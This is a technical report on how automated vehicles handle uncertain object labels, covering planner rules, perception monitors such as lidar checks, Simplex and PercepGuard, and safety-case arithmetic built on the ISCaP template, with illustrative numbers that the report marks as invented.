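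Testing on several datasets can support a ranking of methods by how well they generalise, but a stable ranking does not provide an error rate for a new place. The adapted SAM 2 had the lowest FPR95 on all four of Rai's datasets, yet its FPR95 was seven times as high on the Indian roads as on SOS.

Developers can also test how a detector treats unfamiliar objects by hiding some known classes during training, which avoids having to predict what new objects will appear on the road. NEST's developers hid 5 of 20 classes to choose their settings. A vehicle developer could use the fleet's own recordings to hide each class in turn, and report the worst result as well as the average. This makes the results depend less on the choice of any one hidden class, although all the hidden classes are still things that someone thought to annotate.

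A more direct approach is to measure which objects the fleet encounters. Chan and colleagues examined a way to estimate how often each type of anomaly occurs, so that developers can decide which types to add as new classes. The network can then learn these classes without manual annotation. The estimate includes only anomalies that the network flagged, so it misses novel objects that the network confidently assigned to a known class. Comparing the camera's labels with class-independent lidar detections can reveal objects the camera missed, but people must also check a random sample of confident labels to find mislabelled objects.

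## Deciding how the vehicle acts while a label is unsettled

A planner has to choose a speed and a path in every frame, whether or not it has a reliable label for each object. Four rules address the failures described so far:

1. Keep an object's positions and speed when its label changes.
2. Predict its motion from its observed movement as well as its class.
3. Never treat "unknown" as "static".
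4. Plan for the most demanding class that is still plausible.

### Using what the sensors measured

The first rule matters because measuring speed accurately takes time. Suppose each measured position has an independent error of 0.1 metres, a figure chosen for illustration. A speed calculated from two positions 0.1 seconds apart then has an error of about 1.4 m/s, which is walking pace. With positions one second apart, the error falls to 0.14 m/s. A predictor that discards earlier positions at every label change may therefore be unable to tell a walking pedestrian from a standing one. The sensors measured those positions without using the label, so a new label is no reason to discard them.

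The tracker should allow matches between detections of different classes when position and speed agree. If it rules them out, as Autoware's default table does for some pairs of classes, a label change ends the track before the predictor can use the object's history. The predictor should also drop whatever it inferred from the old class, such as a goal of following the lane.

Class still matters under the second rule because it indicates what an object may do next. The predictor can calculate one path for each plausible class from the measured position and speed, and give less weight to paths that fit the measurements badly. The pedestrian in Tempe crossed the left lane at about 1.7 m/s. After one second she would have been 1.7 metres from a path that followed the lane, far more than any reasonable position error, so that path should have lost nearly all its weight.

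The third rule matters because, as in Tempe, an object that the software cannot classify may still be moving. The planner should use the object's measured speed if the tracker has one, and otherwise allow for a range of speeds. Even an object with a measured speed of zero may start to move, as a pedestrian waiting at the kerb might. If it is two metres from the lane and starts to move towards it at 1.5 m/s, it reaches the lane in 1.3 seconds.

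### Telling movement from jitter

Observed movement can also be false. A detector draws a new box around each object in every frame, and the box around a parked car may shift as other cars hide parts of it. The tracker then calculates a speed from these shifts. *Taming Perception Jitter* (Schröder, Marcinkus and Lienkamp, 2026) describes this problem in a research car that runs Autoware. In one scene, a car parked at the kerb appeared to merge into the lane at 5.0 m/s. Such errors made the research car slow down or stop unnecessarily.

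They trained the detector to output a variance with each position, as an estimate of its own error. The software collects up to ten recent detections of an object, divides them into an earlier and a later half, and calculates

$$z=\frac{|\bar\mu_1-\bar\mu_2|}{\sqrt{\hat\sigma_1^2/n_1+\hat\sigma_2^2/n_2}}.$$

Here $\bar\mu_i$ is the average position in half $i$, $\hat\sigma_i^2$ the average variance and $n_i$ the number of detections. A large $z$ means the object has moved further than the detector's errors can explain. The researchers started with a threshold of 1.96, at which a static object would be classified as moving 5% of the time if the test's assumptions held. If $z$ is below the threshold, the software sets the object's speed to zero and replaces its position with the average.

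Successive detections are not independent, so the researchers set $n_1$ and $n_2$ to one, however many detections each half contains. In an invented example, the two averages are 0.3 metres apart and each position has a standard deviation of 0.2 metres, so $z$ is 1.06 and the object counts as static. Treating five detections in each half as independent would raise $z$ to 2.37, and the object would count as moving.

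On nuScenes, a public driving dataset, the method did no better than Autoware's simple speed threshold. Average precision for vehicles was 0.94 with the method and 0.95 with the threshold, and for pedestrians it was 0.98 with both. Schröder and colleagues report substantially fewer false movements and needless stops on the road, but they give no count and had no ground truth for the road data. They attribute the difference between the two settings to a "jitter band" in the road data of objects with a clear apparent speed but a low or moderate $z$. A speed threshold classifies these objects as moving. nuScenes contains almost none of them, so the two methods make nearly the same decisions on that dataset.

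The dangerous error is to set a moving object's speed to zero. With the invented figures above and ten detections in one second, the centres of the two halves are half a second apart, and $z$ reaches 1.96 only when the object moves at about 1.1 m/s, so a pedestrian walking more slowly would count as static. The researchers acknowledge this failure mode but observed no case of it in their drives, and they point out that the object's position continues to update.

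The test also depends on the detector's estimate of its own error. That estimate was less accurate on the researchers' data than on nuScenes, with a calibration error of 0.138 against 0.056. The detector underestimated sideways errors, so the test is more likely to classify a static object as moving sideways. It tended to overestimate errors along the road, so the test can miss real movement. A safer design would pass the measured speed and its uncertainty to the planner instead of replacing the speed with zero.

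### A pedestrian or a parked vehicle

Suppose a car travelling at 20 m/s detects an object at the kerb that may be a pedestrian or part of a parked vehicle. With the 0.3-second delay used earlier, the car needs about 73 metres to stop if it brakes at 3 m/s², and about 35 metres at 7 m/s². The following penalties are invented and in arbitrary units.

| Event | Cost |
|---|---|
| Hitting a pedestrian at 20 m/s | 10,000 |
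| Stopping at 3 m/s² | 5 |
| Stopping at 7 m/s², with the risk of a collision from behind | 100 |

Assume also that a pedestrian at the kerb has a 10% chance of stepping in front of the car. If $p$ is the probability that the object is a pedestrian, holding speed has an expected loss of $0.1\times10{,}000\times p=1{,}000p$. Braking gently at 73 metres has a loss of 5, so it is better than holding speed whenever $p$ exceeds 0.5%. At 35 metres only hard braking can stop the car in time, and the threshold rises to 10%.

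At 20 metres the car can no longer stop in time, but hard braking reduces the impact speed to about 14 m/s. If harm grows with the square of speed, 51% of it remains. Braking then has an expected cost of $100+510p$, which makes it the better choice when $p$ is above about 20%. The last three columns show the action with the lowest expected cost.

| Distance at the decision | Braking is cheaper above | $p$ = 5% | $p$ = 15% | $p$ = 30% |
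|---|---|---|---|---|
| 73 m | 0.5% | brake gently | brake gently | brake gently |
| 35 m | 10% | hold speed | brake hard | brake hard |
| 20 m | 20% | hold speed | hold speed | brake hard |

A planner that acts on the more likely class doesn't account for how much worse one error is than the other. It holds speed in all nine cases because the object is probably a parked vehicle. At 73 metres and $p$ = 30%, holding speed has an expected loss of 300, compared with 5 for gentle braking.

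A planner that acts on the worst plausible class brakes in all nine cases if it counts any class with a probability above 1% as plausible. It needs only a rough probability for each class and no estimate of how bad each kind of error would be. But on a street lined with parked cars, it would brake for every one if the classifier gave each a 2% chance of being a pedestrian.

Minimising expected cost avoids both extremes, but the result depends on probabilities and costs that are hard to defend. If the classifier puts the probability of a pedestrian at 5% when it is really 15%, the planner holds speed at 35 metres when it should brake. Multiplying the cost assigned to harming a pedestrian by ten divides every threshold by ten. The table also shows that delaying the decision makes braking harder to justify, because each later response has a higher cost or is less effective.

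The planner can still gain from waiting while it has time. Holding speed from 73 to 35 metres takes 1.9 seconds, during which the label may settle. Suppose it settles correctly in nine cases out of ten. The planner then brakes hard for a pedestrian and does nothing for a parked vehicle. For values of $p$ below 10%, it holds speed in the tenth case. The expected cost of waiting is

$$0.9\times100p+0.1\times1{,}000p=190p,$$

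so gentle braking at 73 metres is the better choice only above 2.6%, instead of 0.5%. Developers can estimate the share of labels that settle in time from the times to a stable label in reference tracks.

Slowing slightly while waiting is often better still. If the car slows at 1 m/s² from 73 metres, it has 2.4 seconds before hard braking becomes the only way to stop, which gives the classifier about five more frames at 10 Hz. If the object turns out to be a parked vehicle, the car has lost only 2.4 m/s of speed.

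Planners already use this idea for other kinds of uncertainty. *Tackling Existence Probabilities of Objects with Motion Planning for Automated Urban Driving* (Taş and Stiller, 2020) weights alternative manoeuvres by the probability that an object exists. Its planner reacts smoothly to an improbable object but can still avoid it if it proves real. *Decision-Time Postponing Motion Planning for Combinatorial Uncertain Maneuvering* (2020) minimises the total cost of two manoeuvres while another driver's intention is unclear. *Decision-theoretic MPC* (2023) accounts for uncertainty about an object's physical state, future motion and existence. Such a planner could treat an unsettled label as uncertainty about future motion, with one predicted path for each plausible class.

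Under the fourth rule, the planner can therefore minimise expected cost as long as the car does not pass the last point at which it can respond safely to every plausible class. A prediction set with a low error rate can supply the plausible classes, provided that "unknown" always includes something that can move.

The most demanding class depends on the manoeuvre. In Tempe, the plan to steer right suited a static object but not a walking pedestrian. The planner therefore has to check each manoeuvre against every plausible class. If no manoeuvre is safe for all of them, the planner can only minimise expected harm, which will usually mean braking.

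### The cost of needless braking

All these precautions make the vehicle brake more often for harmless objects. A following driver sees no reason for the stop and may react late. Frequent false alarms also pressure developers to suppress the response, as Uber did with its one-second delay before emergency braking. That suppression can make the system miss real hazards.

The limit on false alarms should be set together with the limit on missed hazards, in the same units. In an invented example, the main perception system misses one hazard every 10,000 kilometres, and a backup monitor catches 99% of these. The monitor also causes a needless hard stop every 100 kilometres, so about 100 of its 101 stops in 10,000 kilometres are needless. If one needless stop in 10,000 leads to a rear-end collision, the monitor causes 0.01 collisions over that distance and prevents 0.99.

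This monitor prevents far more harm than it causes, but a developer who looked only at the share of false alarms might switch it off. The acceptable number of false alarms should depend on the harm they do, including any loss of trust in the system. Easing off the accelerator is much less dangerous than a hard stop, so each response needs its own limit on false alarms. If the system cannot meet both limits, the developer should reduce the vehicle's speed, restrict its operational design domain or improve its sensors, rather than relax one limit to meet the other.

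None of the studies in this section reports needless braking per kilometre. A developer can measure it by running a monitor on the fleet without letting it control the brakes, recording when it would have braked, and having people review those moments.

### Checking the object list against lidar

A monitor can compare the list of detected objects with a separate estimate of which space is occupied. *Safe Perception* (Buerkle, Oboril and colleagues, 2022) describes one that uses lidar. A rule-based filter scores each lidar point by its height above the road and the slope between neighbouring points. Two neural networks then assess the ambiguous points and can keep some of them, but they cannot remove high-scoring points, which the rules treat as clear obstacles. The remaining points form an occupancy grid, and the monitor adds any obstacle missing from the main system's object list.

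The monitor was tested with a standard lidar detector, run at five confidence thresholds, on 3,046 relevant objects in a public Lyft dataset.

| Detector threshold | Missed, detector alone | False alarms, detector alone | Missed, with monitor | False alarms, with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 18 | 224 | 4 | 179 |
| 0.2 | 20 | 115 | 4 | 124 |
| 0.3 | 34 | 45 | 4 | 85 |
| 0.5 | 90 | 9 | 4 | 62 |
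| 0.8 | 542 | 0 | 4 | 58 |

Suppose a developer allows at most 10 missed objects and 100 false alarms on this test. The detector alone does not meet both limits at any of these thresholds. With the monitor, it meets them at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8. Meeting both limits is a stronger reason to add a monitor than improving only one figure, which the developer could also do by moving the threshold.

The four missed objects were largely hidden behind cars that the monitor detected. The false alarms came from overhanging branches, spray behind a car, and plants at the edge of the road. These can persist for many frames, so requiring several detections in a row may not remove the false alarms.

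The rule-based filter alone missed 15 objects, and adding the neural networks reduced this to four. A safety argument that relies only on the rules must therefore use 15. A more sensitive setting of the rules also missed four objects, but it raised 539 false alarms.

The test area extended only 36 metres ahead, barely enough for a hard stop from 20 m/s, so the results provide little evidence about gentle braking at that speed. The detector and the monitor also used the same lidar, so a sensor failure could affect both. The monitor checks only whether an object is present, so it does not catch a pedestrian labelled "vehicle". Any obstacle it adds has no label, so the rule for unknown objects is essential.

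### A simple detector with known limits

Another design puts a simple obstacle detector beside the learned system and lets it override the planner. Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Perception Simplex*, use a geometric lidar method whose behaviour engineers can analyse completely. *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (2022) describes the underlying detector. For an obstacle at distance $x$, detection is guaranteed if its height $y$ satisfies

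$$y\ge kx+b,$$

where $k$ and $b$ depend on the sensor and the settings. From this bound and the car's braking ability, engineers can calculate a maximum speed at which the car can stop for any obstacle of a given height.

Bansal and colleagues argue that avoiding a collision requires no classes. If $O_1(t),\dots,O_M(t)$ are the areas occupied by $M$ obstacles at time $t$, the car's position $x_t$ must satisfy

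$$x_t\notin O_1(t)\cup\dots\cup O_M(t).$$

Only the total occupied area matters to the planner, whatever occupies it. But the planner has to predict the area that moving objects will occupy, and knowing their class helps. The guarantee avoids this problem by assuming that obstacles are static. According to *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026), it also holds for obstacles moving away from the car, but crossing traffic is an open problem.

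Weather and materials also limit the guarantee. With typical values for how air absorbs laser light, the detector's range falls to a tenth in haze and a hundredth in dense fog, where a lidar with a range of 75 metres would reach less than a metre. Transparent, highly reflective or very absorbent surfaces may return no usable signal, and the lidar may miss a thin sheet seen edge-on.

The 2022 design always overrides the planner with a full stop, which causes needless braking. *Synergistic Simplex* first sends the obstacle's position to the planner, which can then propose a safe plan. It also varies the response by lane, braking for an obstacle in the car's own lane, releasing the accelerator for one in an adjacent lane, and ignoring others.

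The lane boundaries come from a neural network, and safety designs normally keep neural networks out of the protective layer. Bansal and colleagues prove that the guarantee against obstacle-detection faults holds if lane detection works and is independent of the learned obstacle detector. In their test, however, the same network detects both lanes and obstacles, so a fault in any part shared by the two tasks could affect both at once. Their driving tests took place in a simulator, in clear daylight, with static obstacles and no other traffic.

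A car can slow or brake for an obstacle without labelling it, and a rough calculation for Tempe shows the value of responding before the obstacle enters the car's lane. The calculation assumes an initial speed of 44 mph, a delay of 0.3 seconds before each response and braking at 7 m/s². If the car had begun to respond only when the pedestrian reached its lane, 1.5 seconds before impact, it would have hit her at about 17 mph. If it had also slowed at 1 m/s² in response to her entering the adjacent lane, 2.4 seconds before that, it could have stopped before reaching her.

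*Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (2023) applies a similar detector to air taxis. Its safety layer checks for an obstacle at the landing site by comparing the lidar's measured distance to the site with the expected distance. The aircraft should not land on an obstacle of any class, so a missing label matters less than it does for a car passing a pedestrian at the kerb.

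### Checking that motion fits the label

Neither the lidar monitor nor the obstacle detector flags a pedestrian labelled "vehicle", because something is present where the object list has an entry. Comparing the label with the object's movement can reveal the error. PercepGuard, presented in *That Person Moves Like A Car* (Man, Muller and colleagues, 2023), uses a neural network to classify an object from the sequence of its bounding boxes in the camera images. If this class differs from the original label, PercepGuard raises an alarm.

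PercepGuard gave false alarms for 5% of objects in real driving data and 8% in simulation. At 5%, a car that passes 200 objects an hour would get about ten false alarms an hour. Man and colleagues found that five frames were enough for a decision, which they equate to 0.17 seconds at 30 frames a second. But their driving data had only five frames a second, so five frames covered almost a second of movement, and the test does not show that 0.17 seconds would be enough.

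PercepGuard is designed to detect attacks, such as a screen on the back of a car that makes a detector label the car "person". When the attacker knew about PercepGuard and tried to avoid detection, PercepGuard caught 86% of attacks that used the largest patches. In simulation, adding the self-driving car's speed and the object's relative speed raised this to 99%. On real roads and in a car park, it caught 43 of 45 attacks. The two it missed involved vehicles moving at 2 mph, which is also a plausible speed for a pedestrian.

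A later comparison was less favourable. *Fight Fire with Fire* (2023) tested PercepGuard on 147 sequences in which cars appeared as pedestrians, and reported an F1 score of 0.781, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct. This result is not neutral either, because the paper proposes a competing defence and its researchers built the sequences. *VOGUES*, which checks whether an object's parts move consistently, reports a detection rate of 96.78% with 3.29% false alarms.

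These tests provide little evidence about ordinary label flicker, because the errors were deliberate and usually lasted several frames. Some errors also produce no contradiction. A person walking with a bicycle moves at a plausible speed for a slow cyclist, so the check may accept the label "bicycle". The check also cannot help with objects the detector misses.

Another weakness of PercepGuard is that it takes both the label and the movement from the camera, so one fault can distort both. Measuring movement with a different sensor can avoid this. *When appearance and motion disagree* (Reifschneider, 2026) compares a camera's label with motion measured by radar to detect hostile boats disguised as harmless ones. Reifschneider tested this with recorded ship tracks in place of radar data and simulated the attacks. A limit on the speed of approach to the protected site flagged 94 to 95% of boats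 that were labelled as recreational and heading directly for it at 15 to 20 knots. A limit on speed alone flagged 12%.

A car should probably check both an object's speed and its movement towards the car's path. With limits on both measures, Reifschneider reports false alarms for 4.9% of all harmless traffic and 12.3% of recreational boats. A boat that stays below both limits escapes detection, but it needs at least 31 minutes to cover six nautical miles. A pedestrian moving slowly at the kerb, however, may be only a second or two from the lane, so a car cannot rely on slow movement to give it more time.

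Man and colleagues recommend sending the planner a warning instead of telling it to ignore the object, because the alarm may be false. Under the fourth rule, the planner can add the class suggested by the object's movement to its list of plausible classes. It then brakes only if the added class requires it. Many false alarms will therefore not change what the car does.

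## Building the safety argument

Cautious planning reduces the harm an unsettled label can cause, but the safety case must still show that the remaining risk is acceptable. Benchmark scores alone cannot show this. Gauerhof points out in *Essential properties for safe behaviour of a perception function in automated driving* that the best method on a benchmark may still not be good enough, and that a function with a lower average score may be safe if it meets its safety requirements.

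### Claims, strategies and evidence

Engineers often draw a safety case in Goal Structuring Notation, a set of diagram symbols common in many industries. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) uses it for learned components. The examples in the table come from an argument about labels presented later.

| Element | Role | Example |
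|---|---|---|
| Goal | a claim | Unsettled labels cause at most 5 × 10⁻⁸ crashes per hour |
| Strategy | the way a claim follows from smaller claims | Multiply three separate rates |
| Solution | evidence for a claim with no smaller claims below it | Results from 30,000 crossings |
| Context | information that gives the claim its meaning | The operational design domain |
| Assumption | a statement the argument relies on but does not prove | The brakes work as designed |
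| Justification | the reason for a choice | Why one crossing counts as one trial |

*Toward a Harmonized Approach* (Loba, Salem et al., 2025) distinguishes arguments about the product, the process that produced it, its compliance with standards and laws, the context, and the soundness of the argument itself. A crash-rate calculation is a product argument, but it depends on the others. For example, good test results mean little if the process allowed developers to tune the system on the test data.

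### From crashes to single frames

An argument about perception has to connect two very different kinds of claim. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, give an example from an earlier template. It pairs a limit of 89 crashes per million miles with a detector that finds traffic lights in 87% of the images that contain them, but does not explain how the second figure affects the first. Their own template, the Integration Safety Case for Perception (ISCaP), supplies the connection. It relies on five definitions:

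- A misperception is a frame in which the system's output differs from the truth.
- A frame misperception pattern is a kind of error in one frame, such as missing a vehicle within 20 metres.
- A misperception pattern is a set of error sequences, such as all those with that miss in at least 30% of frames.
- A hazardous scenario is a situation in which certain behaviour by the vehicle would cause a crash. One example is waiting to turn left while another car approaches.
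- A hazardous misperception pattern combines a scenario with the error sequences that would cause the dangerous behaviour in it.

The combination matters because a sequence of missed detections that is harmless on an empty road can cause a crash during a left turn.

The top claim limits the probability that a randomly chosen moment of driving is a crash caused by misperception. ISCaP divides this limit among the hazardous patterns and leaves a remainder, $\gamma_{res}$, for those the engineers did not identify:

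$$P(\text{crash})\le\gamma_{res}+\sum_i P(\text{crash}\mid S_i,M_i)\times P(M_i\mid S_i)\times P(S_i).$$

$S_i$ is a scenario and $M_i$ is the misperception pattern that is dangerous in it. The three factors are the chance of a crash if the pattern occurs, the chance of the pattern in that scenario, and the frequency of the scenario. For each scenario, the safety argument must also include the claim that $M_i$ covers every error sequence that could cause a crash in $S_i$, because the calculation leaves out crashes caused by any other sequence.

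For the remainder, Salay and colleagues suggest starting from a US government list of situations that precede crashes, which covers 99.4% of reported light-vehicle crashes. That list describes crashes by human drivers, who do not forget where a pedestrian was a second ago when they change their minds about what they are seeing. An automated vehicle may therefore crash in ways that are much rarer among human drivers.

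The middle factor, $P(M_i\mid S_i)$, is the only one that depends strongly on the perception system. ISCaP divides it by conditions that affect perception but not the vehicle's movement, such as darkness or crowding:

$$P(M_i\mid S_i)=\sum_j P(M_i\mid S_i,c_j)\,P(c_j\mid S_i).$$

A final formula links the pattern under each condition $c_j$ to error rates in single frames. Engineers measure only errors that matter to the scenario, such as missing the car ahead, and ignore mistakes about a car parked across the street. If the measured error rate is $m$ in $N$ frames, they use the upper limit

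$$m+z\sqrt{\frac{m(1-m)}{N}},$$

with $z=2.58$ for 99% confidence.

All the steps between claims are deductive, so the top claim must be true if the lowest ones are. An assessor can check these steps once and then concentrate on the evidence.

### A stopped car ahead

Salay and colleagues worked through one scenario, in which a vehicle approaches a stopped car at up to 40 km/h. They used PointPillars, a lidar detector that processed ten frames a second, and KITTI data recorded in and around Karlsruhe in clear summer daylight.

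The misperception pattern was based on the vehicle's tracker and brakes. The tracker lost a car after nine consecutive missed frames. Calculation and simulation showed that, in the worst case, interrupting braking for 0.48 seconds, or five more frames, made a crash unavoidable. The pattern was therefore at least 14 missed frames during an approach of up to 55 frames.

If each frame has an independent probability $p$ of a miss, the probability of the pattern is at most

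$$\sum_{l=14}^{55}\binom{55}{l}p^l(1-p)^{55-l}.$$

| | Ordinary scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Frames tested | 1,479 | 67 |
| Frames in which the detector missed the car ahead | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Upper limit at 99% confidence | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| Limit on the 14-frame pattern | 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.06 × 10⁻³ |
| Upper limit on the share of such scenes | 97.3% | 4.3% |
| Contribution | 1.12 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.86 × 10⁻⁵ |

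The contributions add up to 9.98 × 10⁻⁵. Salay and colleagues assumed one stopped car every 500 metres, which gives the scenario a frequency of 0.0022 per state (a tenth of a second of driving). They also assumed that every occurrence of the pattern causes a crash. Under these assumptions, multiplying the total by the scenario's frequency gives 2.20 × 10⁻⁷ per state.

This limit is per state, and an hour contains 36,000 states, so it equals about 0.008 crashes per hour, or one every 126 hours. No developer could accept that rate. The case study demonstrates the method but does not show that the detector is safe.

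Crowded scenes account for 89% of the limit, although the detector missed slightly fewer cars in them. This is because the sample is small, and three misses in 67 frames leave a wide margin of error. The formula for the upper limit is also inaccurate with so few misses. An exact binomial calculation gives about 15% instead of 11%, which makes the final result roughly 16 times as high. More test frames from crowded scenes could reduce the limit without any change to the detector.

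The assumption of independent misses is a more serious weakness. Salay and colleagues acknowledge that a detector that misses an unusual car once will probably keep missing it. If one stopped car in 1,000 were so unusual that the detector never found it, these cars alone would contribute 10⁻³ to the pattern's probability, ten times the total in the case study. This assumption makes the calculation too optimistic. The calculation is too pessimistic in another respect, because 14 scattered misses would not normally make the tracker lose the car, but there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

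### A monitor built on the same scenario

Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025) reuse this scenario, including the limits of nine and five missed frames, in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*. They wanted to identify the conditions in which a camera detector is unreliable and exclude those conditions from the operational design domain.

Salvi and colleagues ran a detector on 8,753 driving images and used 70% of the results to train a monitor that predicts whether the detector will make an error. The monitor groups images by properties such as weather, place, time of day, brightness and contrast, and learns a rule for each group. The rules are fuzzy, so an image can belong to a group to some degree. People can read the rules and look at a typical image from each group. The monitor formed ten groups and predicted errors in two of them, which the researchers excluded. The typical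 image for one of these two groups was a dim city street at night.

Their safety case gives a misperception rate of 0.232 for the other eight groups. If every miss in a single image causes a crash, and the scenario frequency is the same as before, the limit is 5.1 × 10⁻⁴ per state, or about 18 crashes per hour. This calculation does not use the nine and five frames. Including them would not help, because at a miss rate of 23% the binomial formula gives about a 40% probability of at least 14 misses in 55 frames.

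The fuzzy monitor also caught none of the hazardous misses in validation images from the permitted conditions, and about 0.5% of images still had one. That rate is hard to reconcile with the 23% in the safety case. A neural-network monitor caught most of these misses but raised needless alarms in 77% of images, compared with 3% for the fuzzy monitor. Salvi and colleagues conclude that their monitor can reduce the remaining hazard, but it left more hazard from these misses than any of the four alternatives they tested. The comparison includes only about a dozen hazardous images, so it is weak evidence either way.

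The readable rules are the more useful result because an assessor can see which conditions the developer excluded and ask whether the vehicle can recognise them in time.

### Extending the template to labels

Both studies cover only missed detections. Salay and colleagues assume that once the system detects the stopped car, it gets everything else about the car right. The template can also accommodate labels, as the extension below illustrates. The extension is original to this report, and its numbers are invented.

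In the scenario, a pedestrian crosses the road away from a crosswalk, and the vehicle will hit her unless it responds. The misperception pattern is a label that has not settled in the correct response group when the time budget runs out. The three factors are:

- The vehicle meets one such crossing per 1,000 hours.
- The label remains unsettled beyond the time budget in one of 10,000 crossings.
- Half of those cases end in a crash, because in the others the vehicle slows for another reason or the pedestrian gets clear.

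The contribution to the crash rate is

$$\frac{1}{1{,}000\text{ h}}\times\frac{1}{10{,}000}\times\frac{1}{2}=5\times10^{-8}\text{ per hour},$$

or one crash in 20 million hours. A fleet of 1,000 vehicles, each driving ten hours a day, would have one about every five and a half years. Whether that is acceptable depends on the target for the whole vehicle and on what other hazards contribute. If the target for all misperceptions were 10⁻⁶ per hour, this pattern would use 5% of it.

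Dividing the crossings by lighting shows where the risk is concentrated. Suppose 20% take place in darkness, where the pattern occurs once in 2,500 crossings, and the rest in daylight, where it occurs once in 40,000. The average is still one in 10,000, but darkness accounts for 80% of the risk. If the fleet drove only at night and met crossings equally often, the contribution would rise to 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. The calculation must use the share of crossings that take place in darkness, which may differ from the share of driving hours.

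ISCaP's last step, from the pattern to single-frame errors, is hard to defend for labels because real label errors often come in bursts. In the earlier example, 19 wrong frames in a row would fill the 1.9-second budget. If a label were wrong in 10% of frames, independently each time, the chance of such a run would be 10⁻¹⁹, but bursts make that figure meaningless. Counting how often the pattern occurs in whole crossings is safer, although it needs far more data.

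The extension also keeps ISCaP's assumption that everything except perception works as designed. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) drops this assumption and combines perception failures with failures of the driving policy, the part of the system that chooses the vehicle's actions. The policy's failure rate, including that of safety monitors, had the dominant effect on accident risk in the model. Perception failures mattered little because they were rare in the model. In the label example, a policy that failed to yield to a correctly labelled pedestrian in one in 1,000 crossings would do ten times as much harm as the unsettled label, if crashes were equally likely after both failures. Improving the classifier further would then be a poor use of effort.

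### How many crossings the evidence needs

Suppose engineers test $n$ independent crossings and the pattern never occurs. To claim with 95% confidence that its probability is below $p$, they need

$$(1-p)^n\le0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}\approx\frac{3}{p}.$$

For $p$ = 1 in 10,000, this is 29,956 crossings, or about 30,000. The number rises if the pattern does occur.

| Occurrences of the pattern | Crossings needed |
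|---|---|
| 0 | about 30,000 |
| 1 | about 47,400 |
| 2 | about 63,000 |

At one crossing per 1,000 hours, collecting 30,000 crossings takes 30 million hours of driving, or more than eight years for the fleet of 1,000 vehicles. Developers therefore have to collect crossings where they are common or stage them on a test track, and then argue that these crossings are like the ones the fleet will meet.

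To pass the test reliably, the system must also be much better than the claim requires. If the pattern's true probability were exactly one in 10,000, a test of 30,000 crossings would have only a 5% chance of no occurrences. For a 90% chance of no occurrences, the true probability has to be about one in 285,000.

Separate claims for darkness and daylight need separate samples. The rates in the example would require about 7,500 crossings at night and 120,000 by day. If each claim has 95% confidence, we can guarantee only 90% confidence that both are true. Salay and colleagues say that ISCaP needs a more systematic treatment of confidence for this kind of combination.

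Counting frames cannot replace counting crossings because, as with calibration data, frames of one pedestrian are not independent. If a developer reports 30,000 frames without an error, but they come from 600 crossings with 50 frames each, the data support an upper limit on the error rate of only about one in 200 crossings. Abrecht and colleagues warn of a related problem when nearly identical images from one sequence end up in both the training and the test data. The test then partly measures memorization.

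Crossings can also depend on each other. If 300 actors each cross a test track 100 times, they make 30,000 crossings, but an actor whose clothing confuses the classifier may confuse it every time. With a correlation of 0.1 between crossings by the same actor, the earlier formula for effective frames gives about 2,750 independent crossings, which support a limit of about one in 920 instead of one in 10,000.

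### What simulation can add

Simulation is well suited to estimating the third factor, the chance of a crash once the pattern has occurred. A simulator can repeat a crossing at different speeds and distances with an unstable label added, and it can show what would have happened if the vehicle had braked differently, which a recording cannot. With 1,000 independent runs, an estimate near one half has a margin of error of about three percentage points.

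The result depends on which label sequences the engineers insert. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) added artificial perception errors to simulated driving and found that their effect on safety changed with both their probability and their persistence. Engineers should therefore use recorded label sequences, or at least reproduce the length of real error bursts.

Simulation is much weaker evidence for the second factor, how often a real classifier's label remains unsettled. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) illustrates the problem. It presents the complete safety case for the learned component of SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency-braking system that exists only in simulation. The 1,848 pedestrian scenarios in the final verification data vary in speed, angle and distance, but they include only three human figures: a businesswoman, a child and a construction worker.

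If the system passed all 1,848 scenarios and they were independent, the formula would support a failure rate below one in 600. However, the scenarios include only three examples of how people look. Even if those three were a random sample of pedestrians, the upper limit on the share of appearances that the system fails to recognise would be 63%. Running the same figures through thousands more scenarios would not reduce that limit.

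Developers can check a simulator by reproducing recorded crossings in it and comparing how long the label takes to settle in the simulation and in the recording. Agreement would support using the simulator for similar crossings. It would provide little evidence that the simulator is accurate in conditions with no recordings, and developers often use a simulator to cover those conditions.

### An argument for unknown objects

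The probability of encountering an unforeseen object is harder to estimate than that of a pedestrian crossing, so the safety case needs a separate argument for unforeseen objects. That argument can rest on four claims.

| Claim | Evidence | How it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| The vehicle detects the object | Tests with kinds of object absent from training, at different sizes and distances | The object is low, transparent or too dark for the lidar |
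| The vehicle treats it cautiously | Planner tests with unknown objects that stand still, move or start to move | A setting excludes unknown objects or assumes they are static |
| Failures of the first two claims are rare enough | Fleet records and human review of random samples | Objects that the system missed are absent from its records |
| The developer finds new kinds and adds them to the tests | Dated records from discovery to corrected software | A confident wrong label raises no alarm |

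An example with invented figures shows how strong the evidence must be. Suppose the vehicle meets a novel object in its path once per 1,000 hours. It fails to detect the object in one in 1,000 encounters and responds unsafely in another one in 1,000. If every failure causes a crash, these failures contribute 2 × 10⁻⁶ crashes per hour, 40 times the contribution of the unsettled pedestrian label. To match that label's contribution, the combined failure rate must not exceed one in 20,000 encounters. Showing this takes about 60,000 independent encounters without a failure.

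No developer can collect that many encounters with objects nobody has foreseen. The first two claims therefore have to rely on counts together with simple rules and physical limits, such as the smallest object the lidar can detect at the required distance.

For the last claim, a developer can use the Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical method, to estimate how often new kinds of object will appear. It divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of encounters. If reviewers find 20 such kinds in 10,000 encounters with unknown objects, an estimated 0.2% of future encounters with unknown objects will involve a kind not yet seen. The estimate holds only for the places and seasons in the records and for objects that the system or the reviewers noticed.

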